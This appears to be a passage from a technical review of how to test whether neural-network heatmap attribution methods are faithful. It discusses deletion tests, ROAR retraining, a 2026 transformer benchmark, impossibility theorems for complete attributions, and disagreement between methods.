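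Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect of the replacement on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They replaced patches with black, with white or with the lowest intensity in the image. They also tried attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore a patch completely, so no replacement is needed. These are the deletion areas for three of their methods and for a random order, where lower is better:

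| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM weights a late layer's activation maps by their gradients. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights with gradients across the layers.

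With black patches, a random order does almost as well as the best method and slightly better than HiResCAM. The black value lay far outside the range of real scans, so a few black patches probably disrupt the network wherever they are. With attention masking, the best methods are clearly ahead of a random order, so a poor replacement can hide the difference between a useful heatmap and a random one. This is a larger problem than the change in ranking that Poolpol and colleagues emphasise, because the top two methods differ by at most 0.010, well within the margin of error.

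The study used only 116 test scans, and the network classified just 57% of them correctly. It didn't include LRP or plain gradients.

### Retraining the network

Another remedy is to train the network on images with missing pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new network on what is left. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels contained useful information that the rest of the image could not replace.

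The test takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) describes a comparison of eight methods at five levels of removal with three repeats, which required training 120 networks. This was too many to train on ImageNet, so the comparison used the small images of CIFAR-10.

Integrated gradients did poorly in that comparison, despite being complete. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where removing up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by integrated gradients did not reduce accuracy.

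ROAR doesn't test the original network, so its results are weaker evidence against completeness as a sign of faithfulness than they seem. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the retrained networks mainly show which features matter in the dataset. Suppose either ear is enough to recognise a cat and the original network uses only the left one. A faithful heatmap marks the left ear, but it fails the test because a new network trained without left ears learns to use the right ear and is just as accurate.

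Ordinary deletion tests have a related ambiguity. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus background noise, x₂ is the same noise alone, and the network computes x₁ − x₂. The network uses x₂ to cancel the noise, although x₂ has no statistical relation to the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such an input a suppressor and lists LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, integrated gradients and SHAP among the methods that can give it importance. Doing so improves a method's score on deletion tests. This is appropriate if we want to know what the network uses, but a doctor could easily mistake a highlighted suppressor for a sign of disease.

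### The 2026 benchmark on transformers and convolutional networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers. One was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the others were transformers or convolution-transformer hybrids. Every method explained the predicted class for the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

*Comparing heatmapping methods for neural networks* measures faithfulness in two ways. The first, faithfulness correlation, replaces a random group of 224 pixels, repeats this 20 times, and checks whether groups with higher total scores cause larger drops in the output. The average correlations all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no difference between the methods (p = 0.57). Chance may explain most of these results, because the correlation between two unrelated quantities measured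 20 times has a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the results for single images varied by 0.22 to 0.25. Each group also contained less than 0.5% of the pixels, so replacing it would rarely change the output much.

The second measure, the faithfulness estimate, works down the heatmap in groups of 448 pixels and correlates their scores with their effects. These are some of the results, with averages over all eight networks calculated from the published figures:

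| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | MaxViT-S | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 0.138 | −0.050 | 0.307 | 0.137 |
| RISE | 0.170 | 0.089 | 0.065 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.035 | 0.016 | −0.056 | 0.050 |
| Gradient × input | −0.001 | −0.083 | 0.086 | 0.039 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.107 | −0.034 | −0.328 | −0.039 |

The absolute gradient ranks inputs in the same order as sensitivity analysis. It is neither conservative nor complete, but it scored higher than integrated gradients on seven of the eight networks. This is weak evidence at best, because the correlations are small and the differences between methods narrowly missed significance after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.055). Nishankar and colleagues also converted every heatmap to absolute values and rescaled it to the range 0 to 1. This discarded the total score and treated evidence against the class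 as evidence for it, which puts methods with signed scores at a disadvantage.

Nishankar and colleagues found that methods' rankings for localisation, the ability to place the highest score inside a box around the object, transferred poorly between networks. The rank correlation between two networks averaged 0.35, and it was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention. Grad-CAM hit the box in 98% of images on ResNet-50 but in 55% on EfficientViT-B2, where a random point would have hit it more often. Because the boxes were large, the researchers also measured how much of the total score fell within the object's exact outline. No method they tested this way exceeded 60% on any network.

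AttnLRP appears only for ViT-B/16 because it had no rules for the other designs. It hit the box in 83% of images, compared with 64% for integrated gradients, but its faithfulness estimate was −0.025.

Speed didn't predict faithfulness well. Gradient × input took 22 milliseconds per image, integrated gradients took 480 milliseconds, and covering the image piece by piece took 11 seconds. The slowest of these had an average faithfulness estimate of 0.079, lower than that of the absolute gradient. The timings are only rough, since SmoothGrad was measured as faster than a single gradient even though it averages many. Stability didn't predict faithfulness either. On ViT-B/16, the method with the most stable heatmaps had the lowest faithfulness estimate, and RISE, the second most stable, had the highest.

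The best insertion and deletion scores now come from methods that search for good masks directly. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a greedy search that repeatedly adds whichever image region raises the score most. With 64 regions, the search needs about 2,000 evaluations of the network, and it ranks the regions without giving them scores that could be summed. A method can therefore do well on these tests without conservation or speed. The comparison is somewhat circular, though, because the search optimises much the same quantity as the tests measure.

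### Why a complete heatmap can mislead

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) compared the plain gradient with two complete methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, on six neural networks that plan delivery routes. Changing the data of the customer a method scored highest altered the network's next decision about half the time. The three methods' averages on this test were within 0.02 of each other, so completeness made practically no difference.

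But the methods attributed the decisions to different features. For networks with a standard attention encoder, the gradient put about 60% of the importance on vehicle capacity and customer demand. Integrated gradients put the largest share, over 40%, on delivery time windows. The test can't show which is right, because it changes all of a customer's data at once. The methods may identify the same customer as important, but because of different features. To decide between them, one would have to change demands and time windows separately.

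There is also a theoretical reason not to expect much from completeness. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who sees a feature's score and wants to choose between two hypotheses about how the output responds when that feature moves by up to δ. For example, the output might rise or fall as the feature increases. Their theorem has four conditions:

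- The method is complete for every model in the class. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over a baseline distribution, which can be a single point.
- The method is linear in a specific sense. If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature can take any value in an open interval that extends more than δ in both directions, and the baseline distribution gives some probability to the part of that interval more than δ away.
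- The class of models is rich enough. For either hypothesis, it contains every function that follows the hypothesis within δ of the feature's value and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere.

ReLU networks of moderate size meet the last condition if the hypotheses are piecewise linear. Under these conditions, for any rule that uses the score to choose between the two hypotheses, the worst-case accuracy when the first is true and the worst-case accuracy when the second is true add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

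Two small networks with one input show why:

f₁ = max(0, x)

f₂ = max(0, 1.5 · max(0, x) − 2.5 · max(0, x − 0.8))

The networks f₁ and f₂ both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, a complete method must therefore give x a score of 1 in both networks, equal to the total change in output from the baseline. But increasing x from 1 raises f₁ and lowers f₂, so the score does not determine the slope at x = 1.

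The theorem applies to integrated gradients and SHAP. It doesn't directly cover deep Taylor decomposition, whose scores depend on how a network computes its function, but the example does cover it. Both networks have biases at or below zero, and any conservative heatmap must assign the whole output of 1 to the single input. The signed gradient is 1 for f₁ and −1 for f₂, but sensitivity analysis squares it, so the score is 1 for both networks.

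This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested how well each method predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test is harsh because it evaluates single pixels, while people usually read heatmaps by region.

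The same paper also offers a way out. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a feature. For larger ones, a user who can state the question precisely can test the network directly. Suppose we want to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can move the output from zero to at least ε, and the output changes by at most L per unit of input. Trying n random values never gives a false alarm, and in the worst case it detects the effect with probability

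1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Twenty-two evaluations are enough for a 90% chance of detection if 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a 1% effect more than 90% of the time.

### Positivity and the direction of an effect

Positivity can change how a heatmap ranks the pixels, so deletion tests can detect some of its drawbacks. Consider a linear function with three terms, 3, −1 and 0, whose output is 2. With the signed heatmap (3, −1, 0), the test removes the first input, then the third, then the second, and the output goes from 2 to −1, −1 and 0. With the positive heatmap (1.5, 0.5, 0), the test removes the second input too early, before the third, so the output goes from 2 to −1, 0 and 0, which gives a larger area under the curve.

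None of these studies isolates the effect of positivity on real networks, but the breast-MRI study gives indirect evidence. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over the three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage over a random order therefore came from distinguishing the classes. The z⁺-rule often fails to distinguish them, so it might lose accuracy in the same way.

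Grad-CAM's ordinary heatmaps also have no negative scores, however. Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero at the end, after using signed gradients to weight each activation map for the class. This suggests that prohibiting negative relevance inside the network does more harm than removing negative scores from the finished heatmap.

A method that allows negative scores can still get the signs wrong. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored 116 internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small on movie reviews. They then increased each feature and measured how the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" shifted. The scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated with the size of the shift (0.28), but not significantly with its direction. This may be partly because the methods explained a small classifier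 trained on these features, whereas the shifts were measured in GPT-2's own output.

### Unique heatmaps that disagree

Methods that each have a unique solution often disagree with one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction.

They then measured the disagreement on tabular data, text and images. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Higgs and colleagues found a similar split in their network for the Lorenz-63 system.

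On images, agreement between methods seemed to depend on the level of detail. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a sleep recording. Two methods agreed closely on which sensor channels mattered overall, but for most channels they agreed only weakly on which moments mattered.

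When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve disagreements, in 86% of the answers they either gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or didn't know. Researchers have since tried to reduce the disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes it to differences in how methods handle feature interactions and distributions, and divides the data into regions where these matter less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the methods agree to an adjustable degree.

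Retraining a network can also change its heatmaps. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, reports an average correlation of 0.52 between heatmaps from accurate networks that differed only in their random starting point. Each heatmap may be faithful to its own network, because different networks can solve the same task in different ways. But a researcher using heatmaps to learn about the heart would get a different answer after every training run, even from a method with a unique solution.

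Agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness too. In the GPT-2 experiment, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than they did with the measured effects. The three methods use similar information about the same function, so they can easily make the same mistakes.
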